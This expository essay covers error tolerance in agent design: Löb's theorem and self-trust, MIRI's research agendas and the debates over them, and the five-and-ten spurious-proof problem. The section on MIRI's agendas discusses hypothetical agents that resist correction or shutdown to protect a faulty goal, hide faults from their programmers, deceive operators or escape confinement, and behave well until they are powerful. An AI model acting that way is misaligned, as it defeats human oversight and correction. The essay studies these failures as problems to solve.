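# Error Tolerance in Agent Design: How Decision Procedures Cope with Mistakes in Their Own Reasoning

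## What error tolerance means and the logic it rests on

An agent is error-tolerant if small faults in it cause only small or correctable harm. An agent here is anything that acts on a decision procedure, an algorithm that turns the agent's knowledge and goals into an action. Error tolerance is a topic in agent foundations, a field that draws on mathematical logic and decision theory to study idealised agents that can reason about themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, did much of the work on it.

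A shopper who writes 7 instead of 8 when adding up a bill gets that bill wrong, but the error doesn't carry over to the next one. If she wrongly concludes that her adding never needs checking, however, she stops checking all later sums, including those that would have shown her the mistake. An agent that reasons about itself can make this second kind of error, because its conclusions about its own reasoning affect what it does next.

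### Two senses of the term

Writers use "error tolerance" for two things. One is the ability to cope with design faults, which arise when the people who build an agent give it the wrong goal or write code that doesn't do what they meant. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use the phrase this way in MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, where they ask for designs that are "tolerant of human error". People outside the agent can repair a design fault if the agent lets them.

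Error tolerance can also mean the ability to cope with reasoning faults, which are errors in the agent's own beliefs, proofs and choices. This is a stricter requirement, because the agent has to notice the fault using the same reasoning that is faulty. An agent could accept every correction its designers offer and still argue itself into a terrible action before anyone has time to offer one. An agent with flawless reasoning will still pursue a wrong goal if it has one. A single mistake can involve both kinds of error, as when a programmer enters a false axiom and the agent reasons from it, so it is more useful to ask whether the damage has to be contained by human correction or by the agent's own way of reasoning.

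An error can enter an agent at four places. One is its axioms and proofs, where the agent may start from something false or take a step that does not follow. Even a valid proof can do harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes "spurious" proofs that an action is bad, which hold only because finding them leads the agent to avoid the action.

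An agent can err in the probabilities it assigns by being too sure or not sure enough, about mathematics as well as the weather. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a reasoner who knows exactly how a complicated machine works but cannot tell which chute a ball will drop from, because working it out takes too long.

The error can be in the utility function, the rule that scores how good each outcome is. Soares and Fallenstein warn that if designers train an agent on scenes of happy people marked "good", the simplest rule that fits the examples may give the highest score to human-shaped dolls that mimic happiness.

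A mistake can also be in the choice of action, even when the beliefs behind the choice look reasonable. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that nearly always takes the left path. It reasons that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that a damaged agent would fail in many other ways, so going right looks bad. If this argument is why the agent always goes left, something has gone wrong, because the right path may be good and the agent never takes it to find out.

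Of the four places, axioms and proofs are where we can trace the spread of an error exactly, line by line, though doing so requires some logic.

### Peano Arithmetic, consistency and soundness

A formal system consists of a precise language, axioms and rules of inference, specified exactly enough that a machine can check whether a given sequence of formulas is a proof. The most important one here is Peano Arithmetic (PA), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* describes as the standard first-order system of arithmetic. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each whole number to the next, addition and multiplication. PA also includes induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. Induction supplies a separate axiom for every property the language can express, so PA has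 infinitely many axioms, but a machine can still recognise each one.

PA is a theory about numbers, but it can express claims about proofs if every formula and every proof is given a code number, as Kurt Gödel did in 1931. "Number *n* codes a proof of the sentence with code *m*" is then a relation between two numbers that a machine can check and PA can express. The sentence "some number codes a proof of φ" is written □φ. It is a sentence in PA's own language, which PA might or might not prove, whereas "PA proves φ" is a statement about PA made from outside it.

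Arithmetic can also describe what programs do. Soares and Fallenstein note that, for the machine with the chutes, there is a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the ball drops from the top chute. An agent is also a program, so if it uses PA as its logic and has its own source code, it can write sentences about what it will do and look for proofs of them. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced an introduction to the subject by Patrick LaVictoire, gives this as the reason so many of the institute's papers cite a 1955 theorem about arithmetic.

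A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives three ways to spell this out. The system never proves both a sentence and its negation; it does not prove ⊥, a fixed absurdity such as "0 is not equal to 0"; or there is at least one sentence that it does not prove. In classical logic these come to the same thing. The surprising one is the last, and it rests on the principle that a contradiction proves everything. Suppose that a system proves both A and not-A, and let B be any sentence at all:

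1. A is true, so "A or B" is true.
2. But not-A is true as well.
3. So, of "A or B", it must be B that is true.

These lines work for any B. Now take an agent that searches for a proof that some action is best and performs the first action for which it finds one. If its axioms contain a contradiction anywhere, even in a part of number theory unrelated to its decision, then there is a proof that each of its actions is best, including the worst one, and its choice depends on which proof it finds first. An agent with limited search time may not reach a proof that relies on the contradiction, so it may behave well for years until somebody gives it a faster computer.

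A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, since a contradiction cannot be true, but a consistent system may be unsound. The standard example is PA with the added axiom □⊥, which means "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but adding it leads to no contradiction. Oxford University Press (2016) states Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in this form: a consistent and sufficiently strong theory remains consistent when we add the false claim that it is inconsistent. If □⊥ did lead to a contradiction, PA could refute it and so prove its own consistency, which the proof below shows it cannot do.

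The enlarged system proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, yet for each particular number it also proves that the number does not code such a proof. It also proves its own inconsistency, because any proof in PA is also a proof in the larger system. An agent that reasoned this way would be wrong about its own logic but would never run into a contradiction, so a built-in check that looked only for contradictions would never detect the error.

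### Löb's theorem

Anyone who thinks PA is sound accepts, for every sentence φ, that if PA proves φ then φ is true. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Martin Löb showed that PA itself proves this conditional, written □φ → φ, only if it already proves φ. Leon Henkin had asked in 1952 whether PA proves sentences that are equivalent to their own provability, and Löb answered three years later with this more general result.

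Löb's theorem, then: if PA proves □φ → φ, PA proves φ.

The proof uses three facts about provability, here with the textbook's labels.

- P1: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. A proof has a code number, and PA can verify that the number codes a proof.
- P2: PA proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Put a proof of "if φ then χ" next to a proof of φ, add one line, and the result is a proof of χ.
- P3: PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is P1 over again, carried out inside PA. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* skips the details, which take about a dozen pages.

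The proof also needs a sentence that is equivalent to a claim about its own provability. Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies one. For any property that PA can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that that same sentence has the property. Applying the lemma to the property "if this is provable, then φ" gives a sentence ψ for which PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). The proof needs only this equivalence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against relying on a reading of ψ as a sentence about itself, because the lemma guarantees only that the two sides are true or false together, not that they have the same meaning.

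The argument has the shape of an old trick, Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that S is true. Then what it states holds, and since S is true, Santa Claus exists. So far this establishes that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is S. Hence S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic escapes the paradox because its language has no way to express "true". It can express "provable", though, and Löb ran the same argument with that word instead. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of the following:

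1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by P1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by P2.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 4 by P2 again.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by P3.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, the assumption.
9. □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, because line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by P1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

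*Löb's Lemma*, an online exposition, usefully suggests separating the steps that use the assumption from those that don't. Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ, true or false, and show that if ψ is provable, so is φ. The assumption enters at line 8 and lets us infer φ from a proof of φ. Line 9 is then the statement that ψ is equivalent to, and the rest follows immediately.

*Löb's Theorem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes the theorem as a limit on PA, which can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it also proves φ. The entry also describes it as a method of proof. To prove φ, one may assume that φ is provable and derive φ from that, which is valid even though it looks circular. This is hazardous for an agent whose actions depend on its proofs. When φ is a statement about what the agent will do, "if φ is provable, then φ" may be true only because the agent acts on what it proves.

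### What an agent cannot prove about itself

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is ⊥. The statement that PA is consistent is ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of ⊥", which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥, and so would be inconsistent. The argument works for any system with machine-checkable axioms that is strong enough for P1 to P3 and the diagonal lemma, so an agent cannot avoid this limit by using a stronger logic.

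PA's inability to prove its own consistency is a smaller loss than it sounds. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* observes that such a proof would give no reason to believe in the system, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. An agent with inconsistent reasoning could therefore produce the same proof. The theorem concerns what PA can derive, and it doesn't make PA's consistency doubtful or unknowable. Other systems can prove PA consistent, though a proof in a stronger system will hardly reassure someone who doubts PA.

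Redefining proof to get around the theorem gives an agent little reassurance. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a notion of provability under which a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. In a consistent system this picks out the same sentences as ordinary provability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a system can prove its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense. But the negation of ⊥ has an easy proof with some definite code number, so an agent using this definition would certify its consistency by disregarding any proof of ⊥ with a larger code number.

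An agent can still act on proofs it has completed. Once it has proved "this action is safe", it needs no further theorem about the reliability of proofs. The difficulty concerns proofs it has not seen. To decide today that it will act tomorrow on whatever it has proved by then, or to hand a task to a copy of itself, the agent needs □φ → φ for sentences φ that it has not proved, and those are exactly the cases PA does not prove. Soares and Fallenstein describe the same problem for an agent that has to trust a successor that reasons as it does.

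Designers might add the missing statements as axioms. The result depends on which proofs □ then refers to. If it refers to proofs in plain PA, the addition is harmless. Given that PA is sound, the enlarged system is also sound, and it proves that PA is consistent. But the agent now reasons with the enlarged system, and the new axioms do not cover that system's own proofs. Adding more axioms produces another system with the same gap. The textbook describes a similar sequence, which starts from set theory and adds consistency statements infinitely many times without reaching a system that covers itself. If □ refers instead to proofs in the enlarged system, new axioms included, the agent gets an axiom of complete self-trust. Löb's theorem then applies to every φ, so the system proves every sentence, and an error that looked modest (taking "my proofs are reliable" as an axiom) spreads to every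 conclusion the agent can draw.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the same problem arises for belief. Let B mean "the agent believes". Suppose that the agent can entertain self-referring sentences, believes what follows from its beliefs, is aware of what it believes, and believes the theorems of its own logic. These conditions correspond to P1 to P3 and the diagonal lemma, so Löb's theorem holds for B. KD45, a widely used logic of belief, also has the axiom ¬B⊥, which means that the agent never believes a contradiction and is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥. The agent believes its axioms, so it believes B⊥ → ⊥, which means it believes that its own beliefs are consistent. By Löb's theorem, it then believes ⊥, a contradiction.

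Defenders of such logics can reply that their language contains no self-referring sentences, so the derivation cannot start. Ahrenbach answers that people plainly understand such sentences, and that game theorists rely on one whenever they speak of common knowledge, which they define in terms of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on provability logic gives grounds for a different objection, that combining knowledge and formal provability in one system is misguided because knowledge implies truth and provability obeys other laws. That seems right for human knowledge, but the distinction protects an agent much less if its designers have built it to believe whatever it proves, because for that agent "I believe φ" and "I have a proof of φ" amount to the same thing.

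## Why MIRI wanted error-tolerant agents, and who disagreed

An agent that cannot prove its own reasoning reliable may need to let people find and fix its mistakes. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein assumed that the first smarter-than-human systems would contain mistakes, and asked what kind of agent would still let its programmers correct it. This question was part of a larger research programme at MIRI, and outside researchers accepted some parts of that programme much more readily than others.

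### The agenda of 2014

Soares and Fallenstein divided the work into three parts. The first, highly reliable agent design, is the search for an architecture for agents that will pursue their goals, whatever those are, in situations their programmers never imagined. It includes decision theory, uncertainty about mathematics, and how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. The second, error tolerance, is the problem of keeping the agent open to repair. The third, value specification, is the problem of giving it a goal worth pursuing, since a machine whose goal is to cure cancer might succeed by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects.

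In this scheme, faults in the agent's own reasoning fall under "highly reliable agent designs," so people who later argued about that part of the agenda were also arguing about whether the stricter kind of error tolerance was worth studying.

When programmers find a fault in an ordinary AI system, they shut it down and edit the code. Soares and Fallenstein expected this to stop working with a system much smarter than its programmers, which could acquire other hardware, rewrite its software or build further agents. Such a system would also have a reason to resist correction. Suppose the programmers meant the agent to cure diseases but mistakenly gave it the goal of producing as many pills as possible. The agent can predict that it will make fewer pills once they correct it, which is worse by the only standard it has.

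Confining the agent is a poor remedy, because a powerful search finds routes that nobody thought to block. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that evolves solutions through variation and selection, to design an oscillator. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

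MIRI's researchers concluded that the agent must have no reason to escape or deceive. It should reason as if it were "incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways", and so accept correction while it is running. They called such reasoning corrigible, but admitted that nobody could yet define it, even for the toy problem of an agent with an off switch.

They think two obvious remedies fail. The first is to make the agent uncertain about what is good and let it learn from people. It would then accept new information about values but still resist changes to the framework it learns with, which may itself be faulty. Adding to PA the axiom that PA is reliable has a similar limit, because the extended system still can't prove its own reliability. The second remedy is to penalise manipulation and deception, but the agent would then look for ways of resisting that fall outside the definitions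 of those words.

All this applies to an agent that has a fixed goal and foresees how correction would affect that goal. A program without these features has no reason to resist correction. Some of the later disagreement was about which kind of system people would build.

MIRI's researchers wanted to work on theory before such agents existed, and they picked problems by asking what would remain unsolved even if the task were far simpler. For example, nobody knew how to write a program that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, even for a computer the size of Jupiter. The program would need a model of the world in which it could find carbon atoms, and keep finding them after it learned new physics. A solution in principle was meant to supply the concepts for a practical one. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfect chess by searching the tree of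 possible games. No computer can search the whole tree, but his ideas helped people build practical chess programs, one of which beat the world champion forty-six years later.

Soares and Fallenstein had another reason for starting early. They thought people had to solve error tolerance themselves, even though engineers might one day hand much of AI research over to AI systems, because a system with reason to deceive its programmers would not help them design a system without such a reason.

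### Error tolerance in machine learning

In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, for systems that descend from present-day machine learning. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), took over value specification and error tolerance from the earlier document and left highly reliable agent designs aside. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, the institute's research page, accordingly labels the 2014 agenda "high reliability focus" and the 2016 one "error tolerance focus". The new agenda has eight research areas:

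- **Inductive ambiguity identification:** noticing when the training data leave a question open, and asking a person.
- **Robust human imitation:** copying what people do in difficult tasks.
- **Informed oversight:** acting in ways that help an overseer judge the work.
- **Generalizable environmental goals:** pursuing goals about the world itself instead of about sensor readings.
- **Conservative concepts:** learning concepts that leave out odd and borderline cases.
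- **Impact measures:** reaching a goal with few side effects.
- **Mild optimization:** stopping when the result is good enough. Quantilizers, which choose at random among fairly good actions, are an attempt at this.
- **Averting instrumental incentives:** removing an agent's default reasons to deceive its operators or compete for resources. Corrigibility belongs here.

The first area shows how a design fault can go unnoticed. Taylor and colleagues retell a well-known parable about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. An error-tolerant classifier would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud and ask for guidance.

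Better learning does not remove such faults and can make them worse. A program that learns to play a video game for points may find a glitch that gives it a huge score, and a more capable program is more likely to find it. If the program can model its programmers, it can foresee that they would fix a faulty objective, which gives it a reason to hide the fault. Taylor and colleagues therefore rejected any safeguard that depends on the system not knowing some fact or not thinking of some strategy.

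They also noted that value specification and error tolerance overlap. People want to avoid catastrophes caused by programmers' mistakes, so a full account of what people want would already include some error tolerance.

### The argument for highly reliable agent designs, step by step

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, tried in 2017 to state exactly why the institute thought its more abstract research was necessary. She based her reconstruction on conversations with Soares and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford.

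The argument depends on a distinction between two places where a system's reasoning can happen. Top-level reasoning is the part the designers understand as an algorithm. Subsystem reasoning happens inside the parts that the algorithm produces, and the designers do not understand it by default. In AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, the top level consists of tree search, self-play and the training method. The subsystem is a trained network that proposes moves in a way that nobody wrote down.

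In Taylor's argument, a "pivotal act" is one large enough to decide how the arrival of advanced AI turns out, and "consequentialist reasoning" means choosing actions based on their predicted results.

1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. The default path of AI development will not produce good consequentialist reasoning at the top level.
3. So the first such systems will have it in their subsystems only.
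4. Reasoning that arises in a subsystem will probably come with what is in effect a random goal, at odds with human interests.
5. So the default path leads to powerful systems with the wrong goals, and to catastrophe.

If this is right, designers cannot make a system error-tolerant by working carefully on the parts they understand, because the important planning happens in other parts. MIRI's answer was to find the principles of good reasoning and build systems that use them explicitly. Taylor listed alternatives. People could do the planning themselves and use AI only as a tool, or hope that familiar algorithms keep controlling the networks inside them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was trying to align the opaque kind of system directly. Taylor also conceded that nobody had clearly argued that decision theory and MIRI's other topics were the right way to study good reasoning,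 and that the choice rested mostly on intuition.

Soares corrected Taylor's suggestion that MIRI believed good reasoning has a small core that matters greatly for building capable AI. He thought people could probably build a very capable system without understanding that core, and this was why he worried. If they had to understand it first, anyone able to build a dangerous system would already know much of what they needed to make it safe.

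Cotton-Barratt accepted step 3 on logical grounds and doubted the others to different degrees. He was most sceptical that the first systems capable of pivotal acts would plan in full generality. He thought they might plan only within certain domains, as AlphaGo predicts the consequences of moves but has no model of the physical world. He was undecided about random goals, since training selects for useful behaviour and might push a system's goal towards something reasonable. He thought catastrophe was likely from extremely powerful systems but less likely from modest ones. Taylor answered that any system capable of pivotal acts would already be very powerful, and that selection for useful behaviour reveals little about goals because agents with very different goals have reason to behave alike while gaining resources. She shared some of his doubt about general planning.

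### Dewey's reservations and the replies

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed five of MIRI's recent papers and results on highly reliable agent designs, with help from eight outside academics and four technical advisers. In 2016 it judged the combined output comparable to one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years. This comparison is rough. MIRI thought its newest result, on logical induction, was more impressive than its older work, but had not yet written it up, and only two people reviewed it. MIRI had also predicted that, without long discussions, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress.

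Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, explained his own view in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he put the chance that MIRI's theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or fix a working AI system, and he suspected that such axioms would be too demanding to apply. The work also had few advocates among AI researchers, and Dewey reported much more interest in error tolerance, particularly corrigibility.

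Dewey thought it about 75% likely that other research was more promising than work on highly reliable designs, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Such a system could reach a disastrous decision only through a chain of steps that people had each endorsed. He estimated that mature work on highly reliable designs had about a 20% chance of helping significantly if researchers did little else on alignment, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for the alternatives.

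The deepest disagreement was about how much harm small errors do. Dewey read MIRI's case as depending on the claim that even minor mistakes in an advanced system's design are likely to be catastrophic. He countered by quoting Christiano, who compared the right interpretation of human wishes to the middle of a large crater. A system that lands anywhere in the crater will at least ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, and their answers will move it towards the centre. If Christiano is right, a learned model of what people want is already error-tolerant, as long as its first guess is not too far off.

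Soares replied that he meant mistakes that look small early in a design but are very hard to undo later. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. Soares did not think the code of an advanced AI had to be free of bugs. He expected that a serious flaw would most often produce a system that failed to work or was so obviously misaligned that its developers would not release it. This position is much milder than the one Dewey was answering, though it leaves open how developers would catch a less obvious flaw.

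Wei Dai, an independent researcher who originated updateless decision theory, suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that it was concrete enough to criticise in code, and that MIRI's approach would face many of the same difficulties. Another commenter argued that the choice depends on how quickly AI progresses, because engineers can learn from early failures if systems improve gradually but may have only one chance to get the design right if they improve suddenly. Someone replied that even slow progress gives no warning if a misaligned system behaves well until it is strong enough not to need human cooperation.

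Some people in the dispute were arguing about different claims. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguished four. "Incidental utility" is the modest claim that the research teaches something useful. "Deconfusion" is the claim that nobody can align an agent while still confused about what agents are. "Precise specification" adds that there is a theory exact enough to build at least one aligned agent from. "Prediction" requires a theory that shows roughly how any agent will behave, even one built by someone else using opaque methods. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for prediction, although some critics, perhaps including Dewey, seemed to be attacking it.

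They then set out what has to be true for the research to deserve priority. AI safety must matter, work on the safety of machine learning must be unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the arguments from deconfusion, precise specification and prediction must hold up. Critics had answers to all three arguments. Rohin Shah argued that MIRI's theories would stay too imprecise to support the several steps between a theory and a working system, and Christiano expected good reasoning to be messy in its details. But the case for priority also depends heavily on the condition about machine learning. Somebody who accepted everything MIRI believed about the value of theory could still side with Dewey if they expected training on human judgement to succeed.

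### What became of the programme

From 2017, MIRI focused mainly on a new, engineering-heavy line of alignment research, which Soares judged in December 2020 to have largely failed. MIRI scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, then turned to public awareness and governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute changed direction because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. It then closed its Agent Foundations team, according to *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* by Abram Demski (2024), one of the researchers who lost their jobs. An employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* nevertheless called the team "a slam dunk at the time".

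People who know the work well still disagree about it. In his retrospective *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo calls agent foundations, his own field, the only branch of alignment in which researchers consistently aim for deep scientific understanding. He faults Dewey for deferring to AI researchers who did not yet take the risks seriously, and points out that in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI. This is a fair response to one of Dewey's reasons, the lack of advocates, but it does not address his doubt that the theory would apply to working systems. In the comments on the retrospective, an early contributor whose result is central to the theory of programs that cooperate by proof wrote that the field has little to do with the AI now being developed and is "only" very enjoyable mathematics and philosophy.

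Events so far have supported the sceptics' doubts about whether the work would be applicable. Open Philanthropy's advisers had agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Ten years later, every leading AI company relies on deep learning. In a second instalment of *What just happened?*, Ngo describes how alignment researchers with a "pragmatic" outlook helped three of those companies make progress with it.

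The same events support Taylor's premise about where the reasoning would be. Engineers understand how they train a large language model much better than they understand the reasoning that training produces. Cotton-Barratt's picture of a planner confined to one domain also fits AlphaGo better than these models, which can write software and discuss medicine.

The premise about random goals has held up less well. Language models learn from human writing and human feedback, and a 2026 essay, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, argues that some of the older worries do not apply to them, partly for this reason. Its author still guesses that the work of alignment is only 10 to 20% done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50%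 to 5–8%. The article still concludes that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Good behaviour in everyday use is some evidence against a random goal, but it is weaker evidence than it looks if Taylor was right that agents with very different goals have reason to behave alike until they are powerful.

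## The five-and-ten problem: a proof that makes itself true

An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code and the rules of the game. It should take the ten, but an agent that chooses by proving what each choice would earn can take the five, through valid reasoning from true axioms. Benja Fallenstein first noticed this danger, and Vladimir Slepnev then constructed an agent that makes the mistake, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012).

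### The proof, line by line

*Embedded Agency* gives a simple version in which the game and the agent are both programs. U() returns the payoff, A() returns the bill the agent takes, and x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.

```
U():
    if A() = 5, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

A():
    look for a PA proof of a sentence of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and
         if A() = 10 then U() = y"
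    if there is one with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The agent's program has to refer to itself, which it can do using a standard trick called quining. To keep the logic exact, suppose the agent also has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether PA proves any given sentence. An ordinary proof search leads to the same result if it runs long enough.

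This agent takes the ten unless it finds a reason to prefer the five, and one would expect it to find none. Let φ be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The second half looks plainly false. But PA can reason like this:

1. Suppose that PA proves φ.
2. Then the agent's search succeeds, since 5 is greater than 0, and the agent returns 5.
3. The game pays 5, so the first half of φ is true.
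4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half is true as well. A logical "if" with a false condition counts as true whatever comes after it.
5. So φ is true.

These lines show, inside PA, that if φ is provable then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves φ. The search finds this proof, and the agent takes the five. The proof is spurious, since "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true only because the agent proved it and so doesn't take the ten.

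### Which agents fall for it

The agent above is biased towards the five, because it takes the five if it finds any proof in favour of it, and takes the ten only if it finds none. A more even-handed agent would look for proofs about both bills and take the better one. Its choice would depend on the order of its search. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten, because it can read "the ten pays $10" directly off the code of U.

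That protection is fragile. Slepnev imagines that the game runs a long computation before paying out the $10. The natural proof has to follow the computation, while the spurious proof can ignore it and so may now be shorter. If so, the sensible rule of trying short proofs first would accidentally cause the failure. If the long computation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the agent might correctly take the five because of a spurious proof, and an observer would not notice the faulty reasoning.

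*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly when such an agent fails. The agent has an oracle and a list of possible payoffs for each bill. It goes down each list, records the first payoff that PA proves for that bill, and takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff, or the ten if they tie. Suppose the list for the ten starts with 0 and the list for the five starts with 5. If PA proved that the agent does not take the ten, it would also prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The agent would then record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, so it would not take the ten. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does prove that the agent does not take the ten.

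Benson-Tilsen's general theorem implies that in this game the agent takes the five exactly when the first payoff on the ten's list is lower than both $5 and the first payoff on the five's list. If the ten's list starts with 10, for example, the agent takes the ten. The argument also requires that PA can prove the order of the search, because it has to get from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds that proof before any rival". If that step always worked, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the ten.

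*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the standard argument works only for an agent hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement. Slepnev's example is open to this objection because a separate program searches only for the spurious proof and gives it to the agent, which checks that it is valid and acts on it. A commenter in *a model of udt with a malicious proof searcher* observed that this program differs from a normal search only in ignoring natural proofs, and that this is enough to make the spurious one come true. The objection is right that many proof-searching agents would take the ten. But Benson-Tilsen's agent does look for proofs about how much it will get, and an unlucky search order is enough to mislead it.

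Agents that never compare actions are safe from this problem. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, considers a "satisficer", which takes any action that it can prove will bring at least some set amount, such as $7. It needs a proof only about the action it actually takes. The condition "if I take it" is true for that action, so the agent does get at least $7 if its logic is sound. A "meliorizer", which takes a fallback action unless it can prove that another is better, is vulnerable. The lopsided agent is a meliorizer. This vulnerability matters because realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best one, so improving on a fallback is a more plausible design than strict maximising.

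### A logical "if" is not a forecast

Every step of the spurious proof is valid, PA may be sound, and everything the agent believes is true. The agent's mistake is to treat "If A() = 10 then U() = 0" as a forecast of what taking the ten would do, when the statement rules out only that the agent takes the ten and gets something other than 0. Checking the proof more carefully or thinking for longer won't reveal the mistake. Experience won't correct it either, since the agent never takes the ten and so never sees the $10.

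The agent needs a logical counterfactual, an account of what would happen if a program returned something that, as a matter of logic, it does not return. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of such counterfactuals. The supposition contradicts the program's code, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

The problem remains when the agent reasons with probabilities. Calculating the expected payoff of taking the ten usually involves dividing by the probability of taking it, which is zero if the agent is certain that it won't. *Embedded Agency* argues that adding some uncertainty often fails too. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still apply the same spurious reasoning to that case. Doubts about its own hardware don't help either, as the cosmic-ray example showed.

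An agent could instead ask what would happen if a different program stood in its place. Benson-Tilsen accepted that this gives correct answers when the payoff depends only on what the agent does, but wanted to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) show why copies matter in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Two identical programs play a game in which each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. If we replace one program and hold the other fixed, defecting always looks $1 better. But identical programs must act the same way, so each gets $2 if it cooperates and $1 if it defects.

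Some questions about logical counterfactuals may have no answer. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that only returns "Low" and ask what would have happened had it "chosen" High. They wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent too. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, criticizing functional decision theory, doubts that a theory of choice should involve supposing false mathematics at all. Functional decision theory, a relative of the theories discussed here, requires working out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output, but it includes no method for calculating this.

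### The chicken rule

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev presented a remedy that he had worked out with Vladimir Nesov. Their agent follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that you will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves you get if you take it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is the chicken rule, which Slepnev called playing chicken with the universe. Suppose PA proved the spurious sentence "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". It also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the code of U. Both can be true only if the agent does not take the ten, so PA proves that it does not. The chicken rule then makes the agent take the ten, so PA has proved something false. Therefore, if PA is sound, it never proves the spurious sentence, and the agent never has to act on the chicken rule.

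For the first action that the agent checks, PA's consistency is enough to rule out a proof that the agent won't take it. Suppose that action is taking the ten. If PA proved that the agent won't take the ten, it would also prove that this proof exists and, from the rule in the agent's code, that the agent does take the ten, so PA would be inconsistent.

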